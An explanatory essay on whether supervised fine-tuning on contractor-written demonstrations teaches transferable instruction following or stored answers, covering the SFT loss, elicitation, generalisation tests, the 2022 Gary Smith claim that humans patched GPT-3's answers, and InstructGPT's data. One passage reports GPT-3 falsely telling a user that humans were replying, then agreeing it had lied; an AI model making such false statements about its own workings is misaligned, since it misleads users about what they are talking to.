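# Does instruction data written by contractors teach a model to follow instructions, or only to repeat answers?

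## How contractor-written instruction data works, and what the dispute is about

A chatbot begins as a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining. A base model can continue a news story or a page of code, but it doesn't reliably do what a person asks. To change that, AI companies pay contractors to write good answers to sample requests, then train the model further to imitate those answers. A request together with its written answer is called a demonstration, and training on demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When the demonstrations span many kinds of request, SFT is also called instruction tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the best-known early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT,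 for which about 40 contractors supplied the data.

Everyone agrees that this training changes how a model behaves, but they disagree about what the model learns. Sceptics say it learns a set of ready-made answers, or at most a style of speaking, and that either will fail when a user asks for something no contractor thought of. Defenders say it learns to follow instructions in general, including instructions that appear nowhere in the training data. Both sides can cite real experiments, partly because the training procedure is compatible with either outcome.

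### Why a base model may not answer

A base model asked to name the capital of France may respond with the same question about Germany, and then about Italy. This example comes from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the textbook RLHF Book. The continuation is a reasonable prediction. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that training text contains lists of questions. In such a list, a question is most likely to be followed by another question.

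Press reports on InstructGPT in January 2022 used a different request, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3, the base model for InstructGPT, might write similar phrases, according to Fortune (2022), or might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, according to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that the model was trying to "guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) adds that untuned models also tend to give background instead of an answer, or to answer incoherently or unhelpfully.

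None of these failures shows that the model lacks the answer. A model that responds to the France question with a question about Germany may well complete "The capital of France is" correctly. The question alone leaves open what kind of document the model is continuing.

Demonstrations close that gap. The developer puts each one into a fixed template, with special markers that show where the request ends and the answer begins, and trains the model on the answer. To see the change, RLHF Book suggests tuning a base model of about one billion parameters on No Robots, a dataset of roughly 10,000 human-written examples. At the start, the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops where it should.

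### The loss, token by token

Training works by lowering a number, the loss, which for a single demonstration is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, yₜ is the token at position t of the contractor's answer, and p is the model's current probability for that token, given the request and the earlier tokens of the answer. The sum covers only the answer because developers usually mask the request, so that the model does not train on predicting what users will ask. Otherwise, as RLHF Book notes, the loss is the same as in pretraining.

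Suppose a contractor receives the request "List the colours in this sentence: The red bus passed a green door." and writes "red, green". For simplicity, assume the answer is four tokens: "red", the comma, "green", and a marker that ends the answer. The probabilities below are invented.

Before tuning, the base model gives "red" a probability of 0.05, since another exercise or sentence seems more likely to come next. The loss on this token is −log 0.05, or about 3.00 (using natural logarithms). Given "red", the comma has a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Given "red" and the comma, "green" has a probability of 0.8 and a loss of 0.22. The end marker has a probability of 0.02, because lists in ordinary text tend to continue, and its loss is 3.91. The total loss is 7.82. Training then adjusts the model's weights to raise each probability. If the probabilities reach 0.9, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.9,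 the total loss falls to 0.29.

At each position in training, the model conditions on the contractor's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else, so this is imitation in a fairly literal sense. But training adjusts the same weights that produce every other answer, so a change that makes "red, green" more likely after this request also slightly alters what the model does after other requests. The dispute is over whether those other changes are useful, which cannot be determined from the formula.

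### What a low loss leaves open

A model could reduce its loss from 7.82 to 0.29 by linking this exact request to this exact answer, or by picking out the colour words in whatever sentence follows the instruction. Both methods give the same probabilities on this demonstration, and therefore the same loss.

Even if a model fits its demonstrations perfectly, we can conclude very little about how it will behave on other inputs. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) trained image classifiers on randomly assigned labels. The networks reached zero error on the training images, but their error on test images stayed at chance because there was no pattern to learn. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that have perfectly memorised the same random labels still differ substantially on unseen images. Both papers studied image classifiers,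 but the same reasoning applies to language models.

Loss on demonstrations held out from training is useful evidence, but it can also mislead. Ouyang and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models began to overfit on this measure after one pass through the data, yet human ratings of the answers kept improving with further passes. A model can also memorise some answers and still learn to generalise. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) tracked models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* and found that word-for-word memorisation rose steeply in the first few passes, often well before performance peaked. A critic who catches a tuned model reciting a training answer has therefore shown that it stores some answers, but would need a separate argument to show that it does nothing else.

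### Three readings, and the complication of elicitation

A successful tuning run can be interpreted in three ways. Under the stored-answers reading, training has attached particular answers to particular requests, so the model succeeds only on the training items and near copies of them. Under the learned-format reading, the model has learned what an answer looks like (its length, its tone, the labels it may use, and when to stop) but not how to find the right one. Under the transferable-skill reading, which the defenders hold, the content of the instruction determines the answer after tuning, even when nobody demonstrated that instruction.

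A skill can be transferable without the contractors having taught it. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), described the training only as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out by prompting alone. It gave as its reason that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. Tuning a model to reliably use an ability it already has is usually called elicitation. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that later tuning teaches mainly style and format, is a strong version of the same idea.

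There is direct evidence that base models can match answers to requests better than their behaviour suggests. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model gives a higher probability to the right response for an instruction than to a good response for another, randomly chosen instruction. The base model Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. The base model already usually favoured the matching answer, but it gave both answers a low probability. Similarly, in the invented example above, nearly all of the initial loss came from starting to answer and from stopping, and hardly any from the word "green" itself.

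In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish elicitation from teaching by whether a behaviour was already in the base model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. If a base model gives the right answer once in a few hundred attempts, and tuning makes it give that answer every time, the tuning has elicited something. Tuning creates something when no realistic number of attempts would have produced the answer beforehand. Li and Liu acknowledge that the distinction depends on the budget, so a claim that the base model could already do something is incomplete unless it specifies one.

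*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy and loss curves cannot cleanly separate the two cases, and proposes another measure. This is the sum of the losses on each training example just before the model trains on it, minus n times the final model's average loss on test data, where n is the number of training examples. It is roughly the information in the training set that helps with new cases. With random labels drawn from k options, both terms are about n log k, so the measure is about zero however thoroughly the model has memorised the set. When a task has a format as well as content, learning the format produces an early burst of progress that a careless observer could mistake for growing ability.

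Donoway and colleagues use toy models to illustrate how much a single example can teach. The question "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct responses, including "4" and "a simple addition problem", and one demonstration can show which kind of response the task calls for. If a model gives equal weight to m possible rules, an example that fits only one of them removes log m bits of uncertainty. In this way, a few thousand contractor answers could change a model's behaviour on millions of requests without containing the answers to them. The toy models do not establish that SFT on contractor data works this way.

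Elicitation is also limited by what a model learned in pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was pretrained only on error-free solutions to math problems and had not learned to correct errors. Fine-tuning could not teach the model this skill unless it ran for about as long as pretraining.

Elicitation is awkward for both camps. Defenders can point to a tuned model that follows new instructions, but this does not show that the contractors taught it anything beyond when to answer. Sceptics who say the model learned everything in pretraining can no longer claim that it is repeating the contractors' answers.

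### A ladder of tests

The way to separate the readings is to test the model on requests less and less like its training data. Suppose the demonstrations included the colour request but not the other sentence below, and none asked for a statement to be turned into a question.

| Test | Request | Stored answers | Learned format | Transferable skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | List the colours in this sentence: The red bus passed a green door. | Succeeds | A list of colours, perhaps the wrong ones | Succeeds |
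| Rewording | Which colours does this sentence mention? The red bus passed a green door. | Fails, unless the wording is close enough to bring up the stored answer | A list of colours, perhaps the wrong ones | Succeeds |
| New instance | List the colours in this sentence: A white cat slept on a blue chair. | Fails, perhaps with "red, green" | A list of colours, perhaps the wrong ones | Succeeds: "white, blue" |
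| New task | Turn this sentence into a question: A white cat slept on a blue chair. | Fails | Fails, perhaps with a tidy list of colours | Succeeds: "Did a white cat sleep on a blue chair?" |
| Changed rule | For this exercise, green does not count as a colour. List the colours in this sentence: The red bus passed a green door. | Fails with "red, green" | Fails, probably with two colours | Succeeds: "red" |

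The learned-format column gives the strict form of that reading. Many who hold it believe a milder version, in which tuning supplies the form and pretraining supplies the content. On the milder version, a tuned model succeeds wherever the base model already had the ability. Almost any base model could list colours after seeing a few worked examples, so the milder version's predictions match those of the last column in every row. To tell the two apart, the experimenter needs more than scores on the ladder and also has to measure what the base model does with worked examples in its prompt, or over many attempts. "New" in the table can only mean new to the tuning data. Hewitt and colleagues make the same point about a model tuned on poems and tested on recipes, since pretraining had already covered recipes.

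*FineTuneBench* (2024) tested whether companies' commercial fine-tuning services could put new knowledge into models. With one training method, which hid parts of sentences, the models scored 40% on the original questions, 25% on rephrased ones and 4.7% when a date in the question changed. This is close to the pattern expected from models that only repeat stored answers. But the test covered facts, which a model can't work out for itself, and learning to follow an instruction such as "list the colours" is different from learning a fact.

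A model may fail on altered versions of familiar tasks because of its pretraining rather than contractor-written data. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) changed the usual rules of 11 familiar tasks and found that the language models of the day did consistently and substantially worse. It attributed this to overfitting to the usual versions, which may be plentiful in pretraining text. Narrow demonstrations can cause the same failure. In Lin, Sang and colleagues' *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), models tuned on a single fixed prompt template kept applying the meaning they had learned for the instructions even after the instructions changed. Varying the prompts during training largely fixed the problem, so I think this is evidence about the dataset more than about supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

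### What else goes into a finished model

Training rarely ends with demonstrations, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned from the rankings to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The language model then answered further prompts, the reward model scored each complete answer, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model towards higher scores. A penalty proportional to log(p_RL / p_SFT) discouraged large departures from the SFT model. Unlike SFT, which raises the probability of tokens that a contractor wrote, RLHF raises the probability of the model's own answers that the reward model scored highly. If a model trained with both handles a new request well, only a comparison with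 the SFT-only version can show how much the demonstrations contributed.

It also matters who wrote the demonstrations. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, human-written sets the size of No Robots gave the best results, but RLHF Book reports that large synthetic datasets, which models generate, now work best on most tasks. Much of the recent research also uses model-generated data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes a prevailing narrative that SFT tends to memorise while reinforcement learning generalises, and observes that the experiments behind it differ widely in their conditions. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) challenges that narrative with evidence that SFT can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, or better, given the right mixture and quantity of data, but its demonstrations are solutions that models produced.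 Other experiments in the debate use examples that researchers wrote or selected themselves. Such experiments can show what the SFT loss is able to teach, but they are much weaker evidence of what a model learns from contractors' answers, which may differ from a model's in variety, error rate and how far they lie from anything the base model would have produced unaided.

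## The 2022 claim that hired workers were writing GPT-3's answers

In March 2022 an economist concluded that OpenAI's contractors were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand overnight after the model got his questions wrong. He later withdrew the claim, which was close to the simplest version of the view that contractors' data only teaches a model to repeat answers. His evidence seemed good at first because the same question drew a bad answer one day and a sensible one the next.

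### From the first questions to the correction

The economist was Gary Smith, a professor at Pomona College. In *Chatbots* (Smith, 2022), published on 3 January, he asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. He got a yes (because spiral stairs curve outwards), a question about whether he owned a TV, a no, and another yes. When he asked who the President of the United States was, the six answers he printed included "Lincoln" and a question about the President of Russia. He also asked eight times why Donald Trump's use of the word "great" on Twitter should correlate with the temperature in Pyongyang three days later. The answers included North Korean trade, the price of krill and an apology for bugs. Smith concluded that a program can reproduce statistical patterns in language without understanding any of it.

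In March a student sent Smith OpenAI's description of InstructGPT, which mentioned the team of about 40 contractors. Smith took this to mean that the contractors cleaned up GPT-3's answers, and he checked whether they had cleaned up the ones he had published. He reported the results in Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion*. On 18 March GPT-3 gave the same sensible warning twice when asked about the stairs, and it replied every time to the question about Pyongyang that there was no known reason for the correlation. It also gave better endings to two unfinished sentences that Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both critics of language models, had tried some time before. In one, a host cannot get a dining table through a doorway. GPT-3 had once proposed sawing the door in half, and it now proposed serving dinner in the dining room.

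Smith then made up new questions, found that GPT-3 handled several of them badly, and repeated them on 19 March.

| Question | 18 March | 19 March |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it easier to catch a box or an angry cat?" | "Boxes are much larger than cats, making them easier to catch." | "A box is stationary, so it is easier to catch than an angry cat." |
| "Should I start a campfire with a match or a bat?" | No definitive answer; it depends on the situation | "You should start a campfire with a match." |
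| "Is it better to use a box or a match to start a fire?" | Smith reports no attempt | No definitive answer; it depends on the wood and the conditions |

Other answers changed in the same way. On 18 March GPT-3 hedged about whether a quarterback should lie down before throwing and whether a teacher should assign grades with random numbers, and on 19 March it answered no to both. Smith took the evasive reply about the box and the match as confirmation that the contractors had corrected the answers to the questions he had asked, but not yet the answer to a slightly different one.

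Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, repeated the story on his blog and, in the title, credited GPT-3's performance to an army of people fixing its bad answers. Several readers objected, including a former OpenAI employee who had worked on the GPT-3 paper. Katyanna Quach, a reporter for The Register, then asked OpenAI, and a spokesperson told her that "OpenAI does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith posted her findings under Gelman's article and wrote "I was mistaken", but added that he still couldn't explain the change between the two days. Gelman called his own post misleading, added a postscript and gave it a milder title.

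The idea persisted briefly. In April, Mind Matters' *Soylent AI is…people!* argued that people were composing or selecting GPT-3's replies while users waited, mainly because GPT-3 answered "humans" when the writer asked who was replying. But in the same conversation GPT-3 also denied that the model was human, and it later agreed that it had been lying. A model trained to continue text plausibly will often go along with a leading question, so its statements about how it works are very weak evidence.

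### Smith's argument, premise by premise

Smith did not set out his argument formally, but it seems to need five premises.

1. OpenAI pays about 40 contractors to write and judge answers.
2. GPT-3 answered certain questions badly on one occasion and well on a later one.
3. The improvement came overnight, on the very questions Smith had typed in.
4. Slightly different questions still drew bad answers.
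5. Only people writing answers to those particular questions would produce this pattern.

The conclusion is that contractors wrote the answers. Smith never states premise 5, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Premise 1 is true, but the contractors Ouyang and colleagues describe produced training data. None of them wrote or edited the replies users received.

Premise 2 is true on Smith's account, and nobody disputed his honesty. But on 27 January, between his first article and his retests, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API, the service through which customers use its models. His first answers to the January questions therefore probably came from a model without instruction tuning, and his March answers from a model with it. If so, the improvement on the stairs question is the kind that the tuning was meant to produce, and it could have happened without anyone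 at OpenAI reading his article.

Premise 3 has a gap because Smith retested questions he had already typed in and had no second set of equally hard questions that he had kept to himself. If GPT-3 had become better at all silly questions between 18 and 19 March, his results would have looked the same.

Premise 4 was meant to close this gap, and it rests mostly on the question about the box and the match. But that question differs from the one about the bat in its verb, order and objects, and a cardboard box can at least burn. More importantly, Smith reports no GPT-3 answer to it from 18 March, so we can't say that GPT-3 failed to improve on it.

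### Chance, a new model, or retraining

Premise 5 fails if something else could have produced the same pattern, and there were three candidates.

Random sampling is the simplest of them. A language model assigns a score zᵢ to each possible next token, and the software draws a token with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature setting. At a high temperature the draws vary a lot. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the highest-scoring token approaches 1. *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained On Code* (2021) describes using OpenAI's API with the temperature at 0. One of Gelman's readers asked GPT-3 the campfire question several times and got answers ranging from "A match." to the advice that a match or a bat would do. Gelman tried one of Smith's questions, about tying one's shoelaces together to jump higher, and got one hedged answer,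 one warning and several plain noes.

So a single bad answer followed by a single good one proves hardly anything. Smith knew about sampling and had mentioned it in January, but he replied that in March many answers did not vary at all within a day. He asked about the random grades repeatedly on 18 March and always got the evasive answer, then asked repeatedly on 19 March and always got a direct no. Sampling can account for the variety in January but not for this consistency. If the probability p of an evasive answer was the same on both days, the probability of n evasive answers followed by n direct ones is pⁿ(1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than (1/4)ⁿ. Smith doesn't report n, but if it was five, the probability was at most 1 in 1,024, and that is for one question out of several.

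A change of model explains the changed answers better. *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3* (2022) records that OpenAI released new versions of GPT-3 on 15 March, three days before the first retest. OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* names text-davinci-002, the successor to text-davinci-001, as the latest of them. A reader of Gelman's blog ran Smith's prompts on both models and reported that the answers from 001 matched those of 18 March and the answers from 002 matched those of 19 March. He wrote that the older model tended to hedge and the newer one was usually smarter. If Smith's page had switched from 001 to 002 overnight, a whole batch of answers would have changed together, from evasive to direct, and at a low temperature each would have stayed constant within the day.

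This is the best explanation available, but no one proved it. The reader didn't say how many answers matched. No one established which model Smith had selected on either day in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying its models. *Soylent AI is…people!* found soon afterwards that 002 was the default there. On 28 March, Smith also reported a third repeated answer about random grades, which advised him to consider whether the method would be fair to all students. Two fixed models with fixed settings would not produce three stable answers. The theory that contractors wrote the answers doesn't explain this any better, since a contractor would have had to replace a sound answer with a worse one.

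Smith's critics did not press an argument from the dates. He wrote the campfire and angry cat questions on 18 March, three days after text-davinci-002 was released. If the model did not change between its release and 19 March, and it gave that day's answers, then it was answering questions that Smith had not yet written when OpenAI trained it. If so, the overnight change is weak evidence for transfer. The argument doesn't extend to the stairs and Pyongyang questions, which had been public since January.

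The remaining explanation is that OpenAI retrained a model without changing its name. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, pointed out under Gelman's post that OpenAI had never promised in its documentation that a name would always refer to the same file. He could imagine the company tuning its models weekly or even daily. *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained On Code* also says in a footnote that OpenAI may change its models from time to time. Of the three explanations, this is the closest to Smith's, because his own questions could have been in the new data. But retraining isn't needed to explain the change in answers, because when his prompts were rerun, one named model gave the older answers and another gave the newer ones. Retraining is still possible, since no one outside the company could have checked whether 002 was the same model on 19 March as on 15 March.

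### How OpenAI had trained the two models

For most of 2022, many outsiders assumed that both models were trained with the reinforcement learning described in the InstructGPT paper. A footnote in OpenAI's January announcement said that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" method, but few people noticed it. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* records its author's surprise on learning that OpenAI hadn't used reinforcement learning for text-davinci-002. The author had spent months attributing that model's odd behavior to it. People still argue about who was to blame. In *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one side holds that the company misled its readers for about ten months, and the other that it told no explicit lie but did little to correct an easy misreading.

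OpenAI settled the factual question in late 2022 with its "Model index for researchers". *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) gives the index's descriptions of both models, and *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models for Instruction Controllable Summarization* (2023) reproduces the entry for text-davinci-002. OpenAI had trained both with a method it called FeedME, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model samples that labelers had scored 7 out of 7. It used reinforcement learning with a reward model only for the next version, text-davinci-003.

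If Smith moved from 001 to 002, both sets of answers came from supervised models, so the second set can't have been better because of a reward model that only 002 had. Reinforcement learning may still have influenced the answers indirectly, because Jan Leike said the top-rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models and didn't specify how OpenAI had trained those. So contractors wrote some of the demonstrations and only graded the others.

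The two models also started from different base models. OpenAI built 001 on davinci, the original GPT-3, and 002 on code-davinci-002, a later model trained on billions of lines of source code as well as ordinary text. The better answers of 19 March may have come more from that pretraining than from anything a contractor wrote, which makes the episode hard to use as evidence about contractors at all.

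### Sour milk, sour cream and wine

Smith's single variation was weak evidence, so a commenter on the forum LessWrong tested more. Smith had asked whether grape juice tastes better with sour milk, and on 19 March had received a flat no. The commenter put the same question to text-davinci-002 many times and always got Smith's answer, word for word, even at the highest temperature. When he asked about grape juice with sour cream, the answer was again no. When he asked about wine with sour cream, the answer was that it depended on personal preference. And when he asked whether he *should* add sour milk to grape juice to improve the taste, the answer was that this wasn't necessary but could make a tart and refreshing drink. He reasoned that a correction the model had properly learned would have carried over to the other questions, and concluded that people had supplied some of the answers outright.

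The last variation is the most telling, because it calls for nearly the same judgement as the original but gets a different one. But a model can be inconsistent about sour milk without anyone having written an answer for it. The inconsistency would be a sign of patching only if the model were more consistent on questions nobody had reported, and the commenter tried none. The word-for-word repetition is also ambiguous, because he noticed that the new model's answers generally varied much less between runs.

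The sample is also very small. If we count the sour cream as a success and the other two variations as failures, the success rate is one in three, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. Even that interval assumes the three were a random sample of possible variations, but he picked them by hand.

### The child, the parent and the push

Another LessWrong user thought there would be nothing improper even if Smith were right. If a young child answers a question wrongly, a parent explains the right answer, and the child gets it right the next day, we wouldn't say that we had been talking to the parent all along. Nearly everything a child knows comes from other people, and what a language model learns likewise comes from human writing.

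The reply was that the performance would mislead in the same way as a model's score on its training data. People wanted to know how well GPT-3 handled new situations, and its answers to public questions could not show this if those questions fed back into training. Another commenter said that asking the child the same question again doesn't show whether the child understood the explanation, and that testing this takes a different question that draws on the same knowledge. The analogy seems to answer the charge of fakery, at least if the corrections go through training, but it doesn't seem to give any reason to treat a corrected answer as evidence of a general ability.

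Gwern offered a reason why light tuning might still produce a general ability, or at least the appearance of one. He suggested thinking of GPT-3 as a very large collection of hypotheses about what kind of text it is continuing. The top-ranked hypothesis determines the answer, though others ranked just below it would have given better ones. Worked examples in a prompt can move a better hypothesis to the top for the length of that prompt, and fine-tuning does so permanently. On this view, tuning mostly draws out abilities the model already has, which would explain why a few thousand demonstrations need not hopelessly overfit a model with about 175 billion parameters.

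Some invented numbers illustrate how strong such a push could be. Suppose the hypothesis "this is a conversation with a sensible adviser" starts with a weight of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and a contractor's answer is ten times as probable under this hypothesis as under the rest. If the model updated by Bayes' rule, three such answers would multiply the odds by 1,000 and raise the weight to about 95%. The answer about the match and the bat would then improve even if none of the three mentioned campfires. This only illustrates the logic, because training by gradient descent is not literally Bayesian updating, and Gwern gave no such calculation.

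The selection argument fits OpenAI's remark that tuning unlocks what GPT-3 could already do. Smith's January results support it slightly, since one of the four answers about the stairs was a plain "No, it is not safe". But one correct answer in four is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, and none of the six answers about the President was right. The argument's main strength is that it makes a prediction Smith's does not. If tuning selects a way of answering, answers to unreported questions should improve along with answers to reported ones, whereas if contractors patch individual answers, only answers to the reported questions and their near copies should improve.

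### A test that would have settled it

To decide between these predictions, a tester could first write, say, 200 questions in Smith's manner and randomly split them into two groups of 100 before showing any to a model. The tester then submits one group to the current model, version A, and publishes the failures. The tester keeps the other group private and can't run it on version A yet, because sending a question to the company's server discloses it.

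When the company releases version B, the tester freezes both versions, so the company must keep A available and unchanged. Both models then answer all 200 questions and a rewording of each, which the tester has also kept private. For every question, the tester either sets the temperature to 0 or takes the same number of samples from each model. The graders don't know which model produced an answer or which group its question belongs to.

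The table gives two possible outcomes as percentages of correct answers. All the figures are invented.

| Questions | Version A | Version B, if contractors patch answers | Version B, if the model improves generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, original wording | 30 | 80 | 70 |
| Reported, reworded | 30 | 50 | 69 |
| Unreported, original wording | 30 | 45 | 68 |
| Unreported, reworded | 30 | 45 | 68 |

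In the patching outcome, the reported questions gain 50 points and the unreported ones 15. The 15 points are general improvement, and the other 35 are the effect of having been reported. With 100 questions in each group, chance could shift that difference by about 13 points either way, so 35 is far too large to be due to chance. Among the reworded questions, the reported ones gain 20 points and the unreported ones 15, a difference that chance could easily produce. Nearly all of the extra gain on reported questions therefore depends on the exact wording, as the stored-answers reading predicts. If the reworded versions of the reported questions had also reached 80, the model would have learned those answers well enough to give them when the wording changed, but it still would not have learned to handle other questions.

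In the general outcome, the gains are 40 and 38 points, and reporting a question makes no detectable difference. The dispute depended on whether the true outcome in the third row of the table was closer to 45 or to 68, but Smith's retests covered only the first row.

The comparison still has two limits. If training on the reported questions also improves the model's answers to the other questions, the comparison counts that benefit as general improvement, so it measures only the part of the effect that is confined to the reported questions. A general improvement also would not show that the contractors caused it. Testing that would require two models built on the same base model, one trained with the contractors' demonstrations and one without, and 001 and 002 are not such a pair.

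### Public questions and private training data

OpenAI's denial was narrower than the worry behind Smith's article. The company denied that copywriters edit generated answers, but did not address whether a question that a user types in or publishes can end up in the training data. OpenAI had already said that, for the models in its paper, it used prompts that customers submitted to an earlier version through the Playground, after removing personal information. Smith was also using the Playground, so his questions could have reached a training set the same way, though this doesn't show that they did.

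An OpenAI employee or a contractor could also have read his article and written a demonstration about stairs, or a later crawl of the web for pretraining could have picked up the article, which prints good answers next to the bad ones. Gelman asked for a public log of changes and a list of the questions that OpenAI had corrected by hand. One of his readers thought Smith had been fooled by randomness but agreed with Gelman about disclosure. The reader wrote that independent evaluation was very difficult when outsiders could not find out whether a given prompt or response was already in the training data.

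More recent disclosures have not changed this. In the 2025 edition of its transparency index, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company a score of 0 for describing how it acquires its data. The score is based on OpenAI's statement that the data for its o3 and o4-mini models include information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This would be true whether or not somebody had written an answer to a well-known test question. To measure transfer in such a model, a tester has to write new questions, and can be sure that each one is new only the first time it is used.

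## What InstructGPT learned from about 40 contractors

Smith could only retest questions he had already typed in, but Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI controlled both the training data and the test. They tested their models on requests from customers whose prompts they had kept out of training. Contractors who judged the answers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. This result is the original evidence that instruction data teaches a transferable skill, and it is hard to explain if the model only stores answers. It is less clear how much of the result came from the contractors' demonstrations, since InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning and most of the demonstrations were not answers to customers' requests.

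### Who wrote the requests

In the shorter NeurIPS version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues write that the prompts came mostly from users of OpenAI's API and that contractors wrote a small number. This is roughly true of the whole project, but not of the demonstrations.

| Training set | Purpose | Requests from contractors | Requests from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
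| Rankings | Training the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Prompts without human labels | Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Contractors wrote the answers in the demonstration set and 89% of the requests. OpenAI needed them to write requests because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. OpenAI then made an early model trained on these requests available in the Playground, and most of the later data came from customers' prompts to it.

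The contractors made up some tasks freely and based others on uses that customers had described when applying for access to the API. For a third kind, a contractor wrote an instruction, such as giving the sentiment of a tweet, along with several tweets paired with their labels. The researchers turned each set of K pairs into K training examples, each with the other K − 1 pairs in the prompt as worked examples. The 12,725 requests therefore contain fewer than 12,725 different instructions, possibly far fewer.

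The answers were also short, with a median of 18 tokens for contractors' requests and 39 for customers' requests. Multiplying the average lengths by the number of requests gives about 620,000 tokens of demonstrated answers, including the validation set. SFT took about 0.13% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining. A language classifier labelled about 96% of the project's roughly 110,000 prompts as English, and Ouyang and colleagues think the true share may be 99% or more.

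### What splitting by user rules out

The researchers put all of a user's prompts in the same set, whether training, validation or test. They took at most about 200 prompts from each user and removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt. In an appendix, they describe the split and the limit as being by organisation rather than by user. The test set had 3,196 prompts, fewer than two per customer on average.

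A shop might send the same request for an advertisement a hundred times, changing only the name of the product. A random split would put some of these requests in training and others in the test, so a model could do well on the test by adapting a stored answer. Splitting by user prevents this, and removing requests that share an opening eliminates most of the repetition within the training set as well.

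But two customers can ask for the same thing. One of the paper's sample prompts is "Who built the statue of liberty?", and another customer could easily have asked "Do you know who built the Statue of Liberty?", which begins differently. A contractor could also have based a training request on the application of a customer whose prompts ended up in the test set. Separating the customers doesn't make the test tasks new, either. Customers' prompts fell into familiar categories, with 46% asking the model to generate text, 12% asking open questions and 11% asking for ideas. On the ladder of tests described earlier, most test prompts are probably rewordings and new instances rather than new tasks, but Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how close each one was to the nearest training request.

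Still, near copies can't plausibly explain the whole result. Another sample prompt asks for a story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. A model could have learned from the demonstrations to answer such a request with a story, but the demonstrations are unlikely to have included this particular one.

### New customers and new judges

The 85% figure (±3 points) compares InstructGPT with GPT-3 given only the request. Ouyang and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with a prefix of worked examples meant to put it into an instruction-following mode. Two of them each spent an hour looking for a good prefix, and the team used the one whose answers scored best with the reward model. Contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points). A good prompt therefore narrows InstructGPT's lead, as the elicitation account predicts, but doesn't eliminate it.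 However, two hours of searching by hand may not have found the best prompt for GPT-3.

The test prompts were also biased, since customers had written them for an early InstructGPT model. The researchers therefore ran a second test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Many of those read like the start of a document, such as a list of baby names that breaks off after "2. Theo 3." The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This only partly answers the objection that the training and test prompts came from the same source, because both sets of test prompts came from users of the same company's API.

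Two further tests checked whether the results depended on which contractors did the judging. A separate group hired by OpenAI, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the rankings of four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of contractors they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing when predicting the preferences of the remaining group. They had little room to score higher, because the original contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

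These two tests address the worry that the model had learned to please a few dozen particular people. They concern taste, and don't show that the model can do an unfamiliar task, because only the judges changed. The new contractors also came from the same vendors as the original ones, so they may have had similar tastes. The accuracy figures are for a model that scores answers, not the one that writes them.

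### Why the loss rose while the answers improved

Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT models for 16 passes through the demonstrations, even though the models began to overfit after the first. They chose the final model by its reward-model score on held-out prompts because they found that this score predicted human preferences better than the loss did.

The InstructGPT paper doesn't explain why the ratings kept improving while the loss rose, but this can happen because most requests have many good answers. The loss depends on the probability the model gives to the exact answer the contractor wrote, while a human judge only considers whether the model's own answer is good.

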